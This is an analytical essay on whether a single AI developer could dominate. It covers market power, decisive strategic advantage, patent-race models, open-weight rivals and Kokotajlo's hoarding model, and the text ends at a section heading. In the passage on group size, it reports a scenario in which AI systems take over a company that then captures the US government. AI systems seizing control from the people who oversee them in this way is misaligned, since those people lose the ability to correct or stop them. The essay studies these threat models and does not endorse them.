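# Will one AI developer come to dominate? The game-theoretic case and the challenge from open-weight competitors

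## What is the argument that one AI developer will dominate?

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, partly because these models are so expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some forecasters expect the field to narrow until one developer is so far ahead that no rival or coalition of rivals can constrain it. They argue that the leader has an incentive to keep its best systems to itself, and that this secrecy helps it stay ahead. Critics answer that this argument covers only the leader's behavior and leaves out developers who gain by giving their models away.

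### Frontier developers and open models

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI at or near the highest level of capability so far. The term has no fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines frontier AI in its glossary roughly as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of the day, so a developer can drop off the frontier if it stops improving its models. The developer with the most capable AI at any time is the leader, and those behind it are followers. Who leads can depend on whether unreleased models count. The public frontier includes only released models, while the internal frontier also includes finished models that developers have not released, which outsiders can seldom measure.

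Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and may sell access or use the model only in-house. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases include neither the training pipeline nor the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough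 information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places AI models on a scale with several steps between fully closed and fully open. Google's Flamingo is at the closed end because outsiders could not use it at all. Anthropic's Claude 4 is more open because other companies' software could send it requests. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are more open still, because users could download their weights. The BigScience project published BLOOM's data and code as well as its weights, under a licence that restricts some uses.

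The distinction between closed and downloadable weights is the one that matters for the argument about dominance. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, as Tse and colleagues note, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Anyone who has a copy can keep running it, whatever the developer later decides about prices or access.

### Market dominance and decisive strategic advantage

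Forecasts of "dominance" often conflate two conclusions, one of which is about a market. A company dominates its market when competitors cannot take enough customers from it to hold down its prices or improve its terms. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, published in 2024 by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives an economic reason to expect this in AI. An AI model, like a book or a television show, is expensive to make and cheap to copy. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million, and each further copy costs far less. A successful seller can put its revenue into a better product, drive out competitors and gain still more of the market. NTIA saw a risk that markets for foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, would tend towards monopoly or oligopoly.

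The other conclusion is about decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, stresses in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the term describes an ability. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

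The size of the group that holds the advantage also matters. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States could have conquered the world while it alone had the atomic bomb. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, thought the country plausibly could have, but that any small group involved would have found it hard. An AI company looks more like the small group. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of doubt that he pictures a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, aided by advanced technology, rather than going to war with it. He thinks this would probably happen after AI systems had already taken over the company.

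A developer can have either kind of dominance without the other. A company could serve every paying customer in the world and still obey courts, pay taxes and face a break-up. A secret project that sells nothing might still hold a decisive strategic advantage. What a developer withholds therefore depends on which kind of dominance it wants. A company that wants the market withholds its model's weights but sells access to the model, while a project that wants a decisive strategic advantage might withhold access too.

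The political version of the argument builds on an older idea. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), based on remarks from 2002, describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, called a "singleton". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a tyranny or a machine, but a democratic world republic would also qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. AI is one of several routes to a singleton, since an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

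Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but his claim was about the long run of civilisation and did not identify a company as the probable founder. Whoever held a decisive strategic advantage might be able to use it to form a singleton, but could choose not to. According to the textbook AI Safety Book, monopoly over AI development, very fast progress and incentives to capture power are among the factors that make an AI singleton more likely, while decentralised development makes it less likely.

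### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies where incentives lead when the best choice for each party, or player, can depend on what the others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, counting whatever that player cares about, from revenue to prestige. A best response is a choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given the others' choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

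The game has two developers, each with a strong model that it can withhold or publish. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Follower withholds | Follower publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader withholds** | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Leader publishes** | 3, 4 | 4, 3 |

With these payoffs, the leader does better by withholding whatever the follower does. It gets 6 rather than 3 if the follower withholds, and 7 rather than 4 if the follower publishes. The follower also does better by withholding, getting 2 rather than 1 if the leader withholds and 4 rather than 3 if the leader publishes. The only equilibrium in the table is therefore for both developers to withhold.

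Now suppose that publishing is worth two points more to the follower, perhaps because a free model brings customers to something else it sells. The follower's payoffs in the right-hand column rise to 3 and 5. The leader's payoffs stay the same, so withholding is still its best choice. But the follower now does better to publish, so in the only equilibrium the leader withholds its model and the follower publishes its own.

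### The five premises

In its strongest form, the case for a dominant developer needs five premises.

1. A lead in AI lasts or grows.
2. The leader does best by withholding its strongest systems.
3. Nobody able to build a strong model gains by giving it away.
4. Followers cannot keep up by other means, such as theft, imitation or joining forces.
5. Open models that still appear come too late, or are too weak, to matter.

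Much of the argument for a lasting lead comes from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Kokotajlo grants the sceptics a gradual transition, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects advancing side by side. In his simple model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them for itself. The leader can use every published discovery plus its own private ones, so it stays ahead as long as it has the most private discoveries, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more. The gap widens even faster if discoveries also speed up further discovery.

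In his later review, Kokotajlo adds that a known leader attracts talent and investment, that more users can give it more data, and that big companies often lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. He also withdraws part of his earlier reasoning, about how a lead behaves when measured in time.

Kokotajlo uses military history to argue that a lead in AI could let one project dominate the world. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He believes that at several points in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to that thirty-year lead. On that basis, he put the chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over at 30 per cent or more. He acknowledges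 that the estimate rests on an analogy.

A developer that hoards its technology instead of selling it earns no revenue. Kokotajlo expects investors, a parent company or a government to cover the losses for about five years, and cites DeepMind, which at the time was losing its parent roughly a billion dollars a year. In his scenario, the leading companies at some point "go quiet", meaning they keep using public research but stop adding to it.

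The economic basis for the premise about giving models away is that a developer who publishes weights pays for the training, while competitors get the result free. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, cites a tradition going back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, which holds that a firm needs some market power to capture the value of its new ideas. Publishing weights also has drawbacks that the developer cannot later undo. Tse and colleagues explain that the developer cannot see who uses the model, and that its repairs reach only users who choose to install them.

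Followers have other ways to catch up. They can hire the leader's staff, steal its secrets, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, which is called distillation. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not speed up tenfold just because research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so a leader that sells no access gives followers little to copy. Followers could also pool their research. Kokotajlo doubts they would manage this, because progress in AI depends so much on rare individuals talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would count as one more project, and one project could still end up in control.

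Some followers lack the hardware in any case. According to figures that NTIA collected, Meta expected to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds.

The fifth premise covers the case in which somebody publishes model weights anyway. In the market, NTIA judged that open weights were unlikely to affect the advanced end of the industry much, given the cost of computing power, though they might make the applications built on top more competitive. In the struggle over power, the argument is that a delay of months could be enough to lose once AI speeds up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that open-source models would fade, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. Other forecasts hardly mention them. *AI 2027* uses the phrase "open source" once, according to Andrew Dickson's online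 post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025).

### Whose choices the premises cover

Premises 1 and 2 concern only how the leader's position develops and what it should do with its discoveries. Both can be true in a world full of open models. In Kokotajlo's model, the gap widens even though the leader draws on a public stock of discoveries, which means somebody must be publishing ideas, if not weights. In the two-developer table, changing the follower's payoffs produced an open-weight model without changing the leader's best choice.

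If competition in AI leads to an equilibrium in which every developer chooses secrecy, then secrecy must be the best response for each developer able to train a strong model. That includes a cloud company, a start-up short of users and a laboratory with state backing, and secrecy may not suit them even if it suits the leader. If even one of them releases its weights, premise 3 fails, because everyone can download them.

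The argument rules out closed rivals if the lead lasts and followers have no other way to catch up. To rule out open rivals, it also needs either that nobody publishes a strong model or that the published models make no difference. A defender can therefore accept that some developers will keep releasing weights and argue that their models come too late to matter. How late is too late depends on the kind of dominance. An open model a year behind the frontier might be good enough for most customers, and so hold down the leader's prices, without restraining a leader that could take over the world.

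## Does the theory of innovation races predict that the leader pulls away?

The case for a dominant developer assumes that a lead in AI lasts or grows. Economists have studied whether this happens in other industries, mostly through models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery wins the sole right to use it. In some models the leader outspends everyone and keeps its monopoly, while in others it relaxes and a challenger overtakes it. Gilbert (2006) surveyed this work in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concluded that the task is to find out which model suits which market.

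AI developers seldom race for patents, but patent-race models are still relevant to them. The patent in these models represents any large reward for being first, and secrecy or the expense of imitation can also create such a reward.

### Why a monopolist might outbid a newcomer

In a model that Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, and the firm that spends more on research is certain to get it. Suppose a monopoly earns 100, and two firms sharing the market earn 40 each because competition pushes prices down. The monopolist keeps its 100 if it wins the patent and falls to 40 if it loses, so it is willing to spend up to 60. The newcomer earns 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will spend at most 40. The monopolist therefore spends slightly more than 40, wins, and keeps nearly 60.

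The same thing happens whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together (here, 100 against 80). The monopolist wins even if it isn't good at research, because it would lose more profit if the newcomer entered than the newcomer would gain. A leading AI developer could be in the same position.

But this result depends on assumptions, some of which fit AI badly. One is that the patent is the only way into the market. If three technologies would each let a newcomer in, the monopolist has to pay about 40 for each, and the total of 120 is more than the whole monopoly earns. In AI, nobody holds an exclusive right to a capability, and a follower can reach it by doing its own research, hiring the leader's staff or distilling the leader's model.

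The winner must also be unable to sell the patent. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) showed that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. For example, if a newcomer can develop the technology for 20 and the monopolist for 30, the newcomer can develop it and sell the monopolist the patent for between 40 and 60. Both are then better off than if they competed. The market stays a monopoly, but the monopolist no longer does the research.

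Finally, the model has a single incumbent, whereas AI has several leading developers. Gilbert describes a 1985 result by John Vickers for a market that many similar firms already share. If the new technology is only a small improvement, an outsider will bid more for it than an established firm, because the outsider gains almost the whole profit of being in the market, while the established firm only adds a little to the profit it already earns. In Jan Boone's 2000 model, by contrast, firms start with different costs, and if they compete fiercely, the most efficient firm values a further improvement most and tends to stay in front. If they compete weakly, the least efficient firm values it most. Fierce price competition between AI developers is therefore weaker evidence against lasting dominance than it seems, since in Boone's model it helps the most efficient firm keep its lead.

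A further problem arises when the rival gives its model away, because the rival's gain no longer comes out of the profit that the monopolist is defending. The newcomer's limit of 40 is the profit it expects from selling the product. A developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that profit for a gain elsewhere. Suppose a free competitor would cut the monopolist's profit from 100 to 10. The monopolist would then pay up to 90 to prevent the release, which is enough to outbid a rival that values the release at 70 but not one that values it at 120. In practice there is no auction, since a leader cannot buy a right that stops everyone else from publishing.

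### Why an incumbent might invest less

In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making a discovery by a given date but doesn't guarantee it. If a firm's success rate is *h*, the probability that it has made the discovery by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). At a rate of 0.2 a year, the probability is about 18 per cent after one year and 63 per cent after five.

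When research is uncertain, the incumbent has less reason to hurry than a challenger. Suppose the incumbent earns 50 a year from its current technology, and a breakthrough would earn whichever firm makes it 100 a year. Bringing the breakthrough forward by a year is worth 100 to a challenger that earns nothing today, but only 50 to the incumbent, which would lose the 50 it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it dates back to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1962. It disappears in the bidding model because the incumbent loses its old profit whichever firm wins the patent. With uncertain research, the incumbent keeps earning 50 a year until someone succeeds.

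Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. She therefore thought persistent monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

Even an incumbent that spends more than each of its rivals may not stay ahead. Gilbert gives the example of an incumbent with eight challengers, all equally good at research, in which the incumbent spends twice as much as each challenger. It does a fifth of the total spending, so it has a 20 per cent chance of making the next discovery.

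Reinganum's result holds most clearly for a drastic innovation, one so much better that the old technology no longer limits the price the inventor can charge. If the old technology remains a close substitute, the incumbent can have the advantage. Gilbert reports plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. In AI, then, a modest improvement on existing models favours the leader, while a breakthrough that makes them worthless gives challengers the stronger incentive. Forecasts of a dominant developer usually assume such breakthroughs. In defence of those forecasts, the model also implies that the leader would not relax if it expected a rival to succeed soon. When a rival is very likely to make a drastic discovery, the incumbent can no longer count on its old profit, so its incentive becomes as strong as the rival's.

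The replacement effect also depends on how easily outsiders can join the race. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* considers an incumbent that can commit itself to a research budget while anyone may enter. Outsiders then join until one more would only break even. If the incumbent spends less, more outsiders enter and the breakthrough comes no later, so spending less doesn't protect its old profit. The incumbent therefore has more reason to invest than any outsider, and a monopoly that persists for some time can be a sign of open competition.

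### When a small lead makes followers give up

In Reinganum's model, past research does not help with future research, so no firm is ever ahead in the race itself. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead assumes that the longer a firm has worked on the problem, the more likely it is to solve it in the next month.

In the basic model, a firm expects to lose money at first because its chance of success starts low and grows with experience. If the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a year, a beginner with a 5 per cent chance of success each year can expect to lose 5 a year. Once experience raises that chance to 20 per cent, the firm can expect to gain 10 a year. The race as a whole is worth running for one firm but not for two. One firm starts slightly earlier, and neither can speed up, so the early starter always has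 more experience.

The follower quits at once, however small the leader's head start. Both firms can work out that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. Once there, the leader will never quit, and the follower, still short of that point, would lose money by continuing. Since the follower would have to give up then, it has no reason to spend money until then, and the leader can expect it to quit. The follower quits even though, with luck, it might have made the discovery first.

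Followers keep competing if they can jump into the lead, which economists call leapfrogging. This can happen when research has stages. A firm that is behind may be the first to make a preliminary discovery, which gives it a better chance of winning the patent than a rival still working on the earlier stage. In AI, developing a new training method might be such a stage.

Followers can also leapfrog the leader if it cannot see what they are doing. In another version by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm learns of its rival's progress only at the end of each period. Suppose the prize is 100, and a firm can pay 5 to move one step in a period or 15 to move two. When six or fewer steps remain, the firms behave as follows.

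| Gap between the firms | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both firms take two steps | Both firms take two steps |
| One step | Chooses at random between one step and two | Chooses at random between two steps and quitting |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step at a time | Quits |

The firms randomise because each would do worse if it were predictable. If the follower knew that the leader would take the cheap single step, it would sprint and draw level. If it knew that the leader would sprint, it would quit, and the leader would have wasted its money. With these costs, when the leader is three steps from the end and the follower is four, the follower quits with a probability of eight ninths in equilibrium. When the firms are level with six steps to go, each spends 45 for an even chance of winning 100.

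When firms see each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower quit. If they could watch each other continuously, any lead would be enough. This is a problem for the argument that secrecy helps an AI leader to dominate, because a leader that hides its progress also hides the evidence that would persuade its rivals to stop. Someone defending the argument might accept that rivals will keep trying and claim that a leader that keeps its discoveries secret will outpace them anyway, but that is a separate claim about the speed of research.

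Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions in models from the same decade. Gilbert compares one of these models to a sailing race in which the boat in front can stay ahead without going faster, by taking the wind from the boats behind. The strongest firm in such a race may be the one that values the prize more or has lower research costs, rather than the one with the most experience. When luck decides how long each stage takes, a follower can overtake, but a firm that completes a stage typically spends at least as much as before, and the leader remains more likely to win.

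That tendency also has exceptions. Ulrich Doraszelski showed in 2003 that a leader may spend less if its accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries. A follower with less knowledge has to spend more, and so may close the gap. The follower always invests more than the leader if each extra year of experience adds less than the one before. If each year adds more, the follower invests more than the leader only after it has built up enough knowledge of its own. Studies of real industries give some support to the idea of catching up. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three, published between 1995 and 2004, in which firms that were behind worked to catch up.

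In all these races, only the winner gets a prize. Without a patent, followers can benefit from the leader's work through spillovers, such as published methods or ideas that departing staff take with them. This makes catching up cheaper, but it also reduces everyone's reward for research. Gilbert describes a case in which the first inventor keeps the market even without a patent. If competition from a second firm with the same technology would force the price down to the cost of production, the second firm could never recover its research spending, so it stays out.

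AI developers still entered the market. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of a working paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted 14 companies whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. Prices were so low that some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. The companies may have been spending in the hope of leading the next generation of models, or for gains elsewhere in their business. The prospect of a near-zero price does not deter a developer with gains elsewhere, and such a developer may even set that price itself.

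### Do AI leads feed on themselves?

A lead could also grow through the market, in ways that the patent models leave out. The best known is the data flywheel, in which a better model attracts more users, and their conversations provide data for improving the model, which attracts still more users. INET adds that users may stay with a system they have learned to use, and that early leaders have secured scarce computing power and talent. Revenue matters because the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year over the past 15 years. INET also describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the leader uses its best AI to build the next one.

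*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects most of this. It argues that the flywheel has lost its force since late 2024, when developers turned to reinforcement learning as their main way of improving models. A model now learns by attempting problems in virtual environments that check its answers, so a developer depends less on human text and more on engineers who can build good environments. A large user base does not guarantee a lasting monopoly either, since MySpace lost its users to Facebook.

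Their argument about data is plausible, but even if user data now gives the leader less of an advantage, revenue still gives it one. Engineers, environments and the computing power for training runs all cost money, and a developer with more revenue can pay for more of them.

That loop also underlies the argument by law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. A second firm would have to pay for training again. Their proposed remedies include regulating prices and creating public alternatives. Goldstein and Salib answer that the training cost is small relative to the market. In their rough figures, OpenAI spends $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on running its models, and brings in more than $10 billion. If two firms each trained a model and split the customers, the total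 cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, which the revenue would still cover.

However, two firms would probably earn less revenue than one, because they would cut prices. Such cuts can leave firms barely able to cover their running costs, as in INET's account of AI laboratories. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier companies lose money, but think the losses come more from heavy investment in research and growth than from earlier models failing to pay for themselves. They also warn regulators against removing all market power, citing Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's work on growth, in which the prospect of some monopoly profit gives firms a reason to innovate. That prospect can also draw challengers into the race.

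Goldstein and Salib put more weight on the falling cost of catching up. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They add that returns to computing power diminish so steeply that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If, for example, performance rose with the tenth root of computing power, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79 per cent of the leader's performance.

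More efficient training alone would produce a longer delay than the six months Goldstein and Salib describe. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to match the leader's current model. If the follower's computing power also grew at the rate INET gives for frontier models, the wait would fall to about 11 months. Followers who match it sooner must have started closer to the leader or be learning from it in other ways. The leader will have a better model by then, so efficiency gains can explain why a follower stays a fixed distance behind without implying that it ever catches up.

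Google's history counts against the idea that these loops are already strong. In 2017 it had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had more money and computing power than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Both had large investments from established technology companies, which suggests that a challenger may need a rich backer. But Goldstein and Salib point out that those companies did not own the start-ups outright.

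Leaders can lose talent as well as attract it. Gilbert recounts how engineers left Shockley Semiconductor to found Fairchild, and then left Fairchild to found companies such as Intel and AMD. He also describes a study by Paul Gompers, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein of several hundred firms that raised venture capital between 1986 and 1999, 70 of which had former IBM employees on their management teams. Established companies produced more of these start-ups when their growth slowed, so a leader may keep its staff while it is pulling ahead and lose them once it falters.

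The loop in which AI speeds up AI research is harder to judge from such cases, because no earlier industry had a product that could do much of the research needed to improve it. If this loop becomes strong enough, the past failure of the other loops to secure a lead will be weak evidence about whether the leading AI developer pulls away.

### How often the lead has changed hands

Among released models, the lead has changed often. Epoch AI's 2026 series records 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published in April 2026, describes similar swings in the business. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. By the spring, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quickly ranked among the top models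 on important benchmarks. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch.

This record counts against two of the stronger claims. If a small lead made followers quit, they would have quit by now. If user data or customer loyalty gave the leader a decisive advantage, one company should have held first place for much longer than a few weeks.

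Frequent changes in first place are weaker evidence about who is ahead in research, because rankings of released models depend on when developers release them. If two developers progressed at the same speed and each released a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, first place would change hands every two months even though neither had overtaken the other in research. A developer that stopped releasing models would fall down the ranking even if its unreleased models were pulling ahead. Frequent changes are also weak evidence of the size of the gaps, since a one-point lead and a twenty-point lead both count as a lead.

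Turnover at the top also doesn't mean that newcomers can get there. Etro argues that a market with continuous leapfrogging "must hide some barriers to entry", because in his model an incumbent facing free entry would invest enough to keep its lead more often. That may be too strong for AI, where luck and release dates can also change who leads. But a handful of closed developers could keep trading first place whether the best open-weight model was one month or three years behind them.

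## What happens to a lead when the leader hoards its discoveries?

Even if rivals don't quit, a leader might widen its lead by keeping its discoveries to itself. Sceptics doubt this because it seems to require one company to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo built his 2019 model to show that the company wouldn't have to, but in January 2021 he withdrew a central step of the argument after noticing that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead.

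### Why the project with the largest hoard leads

In the model, each project can use its own hoarded discoveries plus everything anyone has published. Suppose the leader makes 20 discoveries a year and hoards them all, while nine rivals each make 10 a year, publishing five and hoarding five.

After four years the rivals have made 360 discoveries and the leader 80. The rivals have published 180 of theirs, which everyone can use, and each has a private hoard of 20. The leader can therefore use 260 discoveries and each rival only 200. Although the rivals together discover more than four times as much as the leader, the gap grows by 15 discoveries a year because no rival can use another's hoard. Even if the leader made only 10 discoveries a year, like each rival, it would still gain five a year on each of them by publishing none.

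These rates are constant. The gap would widen faster still if, as Kokotajlo expected, having more ideas also made a project's research faster.

The nine rivals could overtake the leader at once by pooling their hoards, since together they have 360 ideas. They would also have to stop publishing, or the leader would keep using their work. Kokotajlo considered a similar objection, that if an industrial power had hoarded its technology, other countries could have united against it and withheld theirs. He doubted that AI developers would manage this, and he thought that only a few people would control such an alliance, however many members it had.

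### Leaks and money

Unpublished ideas can also escape through leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo predicted that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, but only tentatively, because AI might make spying easier or harder.

Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He thinks an AI company could protect its discoveries better, because it has far fewer places to steal from than a whole economy and because thieves would have a few years at most instead of decades. But AI companies may already leak a good deal. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo reported that security experts at major AI laboratories assume China's Communist Party has probably penetrated those laboratories.

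He expects investors to cover a secretive leader's losses for years, but that is doubtful if AI speeds up the whole economy. Suppose the economy doubles every year and investors give the leader a fund worth 1 per cent of it. Three years later the same fund is worth an eighth of 1 per cent of the economy, and the leader has to bid for chips and electricity against companies that have been selling AI all along. A government could fund a secretive project for longer, because its tax revenue would grow with the economy.

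### Thirty years ahead

To judge how large a lead would be decisive, Kokotajlo used the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He used comparisons like this to estimate that a thirty-year lead in the industrial era, or a three-year lead if progress were ten times as fast, would be decisive.

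His scenario starts with a leader one year ahead, a gap he considered normal for technology projects. Midway through, spying, leaks and sales have cut the lead to six months. He thought six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but that would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster, not the 10 to 100 times he had originally assumed. At the speeds he had originally assumed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of 30 years.

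The ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. The analogy is also extended from nations to companies with little adjustment. A nation thirty years ahead already has better ships, aircraft and factories in use, while a company with a hoard of discoveries still has to build whatever they make possible.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in clock time

Kokotajlo explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the mistake lies in the step from having a lead to keeping it. A lead can be measured in ideas or in time. If the leader has hoarded 100 ideas and a follower has 10, the leader is 90 ideas ahead. The lead in time, called the clock-time lag, is how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has now. A gap of 90 ideas is a lag of three years if the follower gains 30 ideas a year, but only 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it gains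 300 a year.

The original argument assumed that a lead of up to three years, which Kokotajlo regarded as reasonably common, could last while progress sped up. The table shows what happens instead if everyone progresses ten times faster and the gap in ideas stays the same.

| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the follower gains each year | 30 | 300 |
| Lead needed to take over the world | 30 years (900 ideas) | 3 years (900 ideas) |
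| Lead the leader has | 3 years (90 ideas) | 0.3 years (90 ideas) |

Measured in years, the lead it needs and the lead it holds have both shrunk to a tenth of what they were. To be three years ahead at the new speed, it would have to increase its advantage from 90 ideas to 900. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

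In practice the gap would not stay at exactly 90 ideas. How fast it grows depends mainly on how much of the progress is public.

### If everyone hoards everything

Suppose nobody publishes, and each project's speed depends only on how many ideas it has. The leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and each doubles its total every year.

| Year | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas | Gap in ideas | Clock-time lag |
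|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 year |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 1 year |
| 3 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 1 year |

Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

If the follower has *F*(*t*) ideas at time *t* and is *T* years behind, the leader has *F*(*t* + *T*). With steady exponential growth, *F*(*t*) = *F*₀e^(*rt*), and the gap in ideas is *F*₀e^(*rt*)(e^(*rT*) − 1). This gap grows at the same rate, *r*, as the stocks of ideas, while *T* stays constant. The lag also stays fixed if each doubling takes less time than the last, or if ideas become harder to find and growth slows, as long as the follower, on reaching any given point, goes on from there exactly as the leader did.

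Kokotajlo's original argument holds in this scenario because the lead stays at three years. When progress becomes ten times faster, those three years amount to 900 ideas instead of 90.

A fixed time lag can also produce a rapidly growing gap in power. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, models countries whose economies grow faster the larger they are. Without trade or copying, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) at time *t*, where *k* sets the pace of growth. If *k* is 0.1 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, they reach 20 and about 1.8 after four and a half years. The larger economy is then eleven times the size of the smaller, even though the smaller has stayed exactly five years behind. The formula makes the larger economy infinite after five years, so it can only describe growth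 up to some physical limit.

Davidson points out that trade changes the comparison, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. A country with 25 per cent of the world's output that refused to trade would fall further behind the rest of the world, much as the hoarding leader would fall behind nine rivals who shared their work.

### If most progress is public

In Kokotajlo's second case, the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public research. He likens public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally.

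Suppose the leader is again 90 ideas ahead, and after the speed-up it gains 300 ideas a year, 270 from public research and 30 of its own. If the follower gets the same 270 and makes 25 discoveries of its own, the gap grows by five ideas a year and reaches 115 after five years. The follower, gaining 295 ideas a year, can cover that gap in about 0.4 years. Even a follower that discovered nothing and only read what others published would be 240 ideas behind after five years, or about 0.9 years at its speed of 270 a year. In both cases the lag is shorter than the three years the leader still needs to take over the world, whereas before the speed-up the lag was also three years.

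Kokotajlo still held that a decisive strategic advantage was possible. But he told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the lag shrinks on its own to the extent that many projects share in the progress.

He thought a company might still succeed if it did a large part of the research itself. He suggested that 30 per cent of strategically relevant progress at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough, but gave no calculation for this figure. In the model, a follower that does no research of its own still receives the public 70 per cent, so in the long run the leader has about 1.4 times as many ideas as the follower (1 divided by 0.7). With a private share of 10 per cent, the ratio would be 1.1. A ratio of 1.4 doesn't sound like enough to conquer the world, although 40 per cent more ideas might include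 a few that matter enormously. The leader's share could also rise above 30 per cent if its growing hoard sped up its research.

### How fast secrets escape

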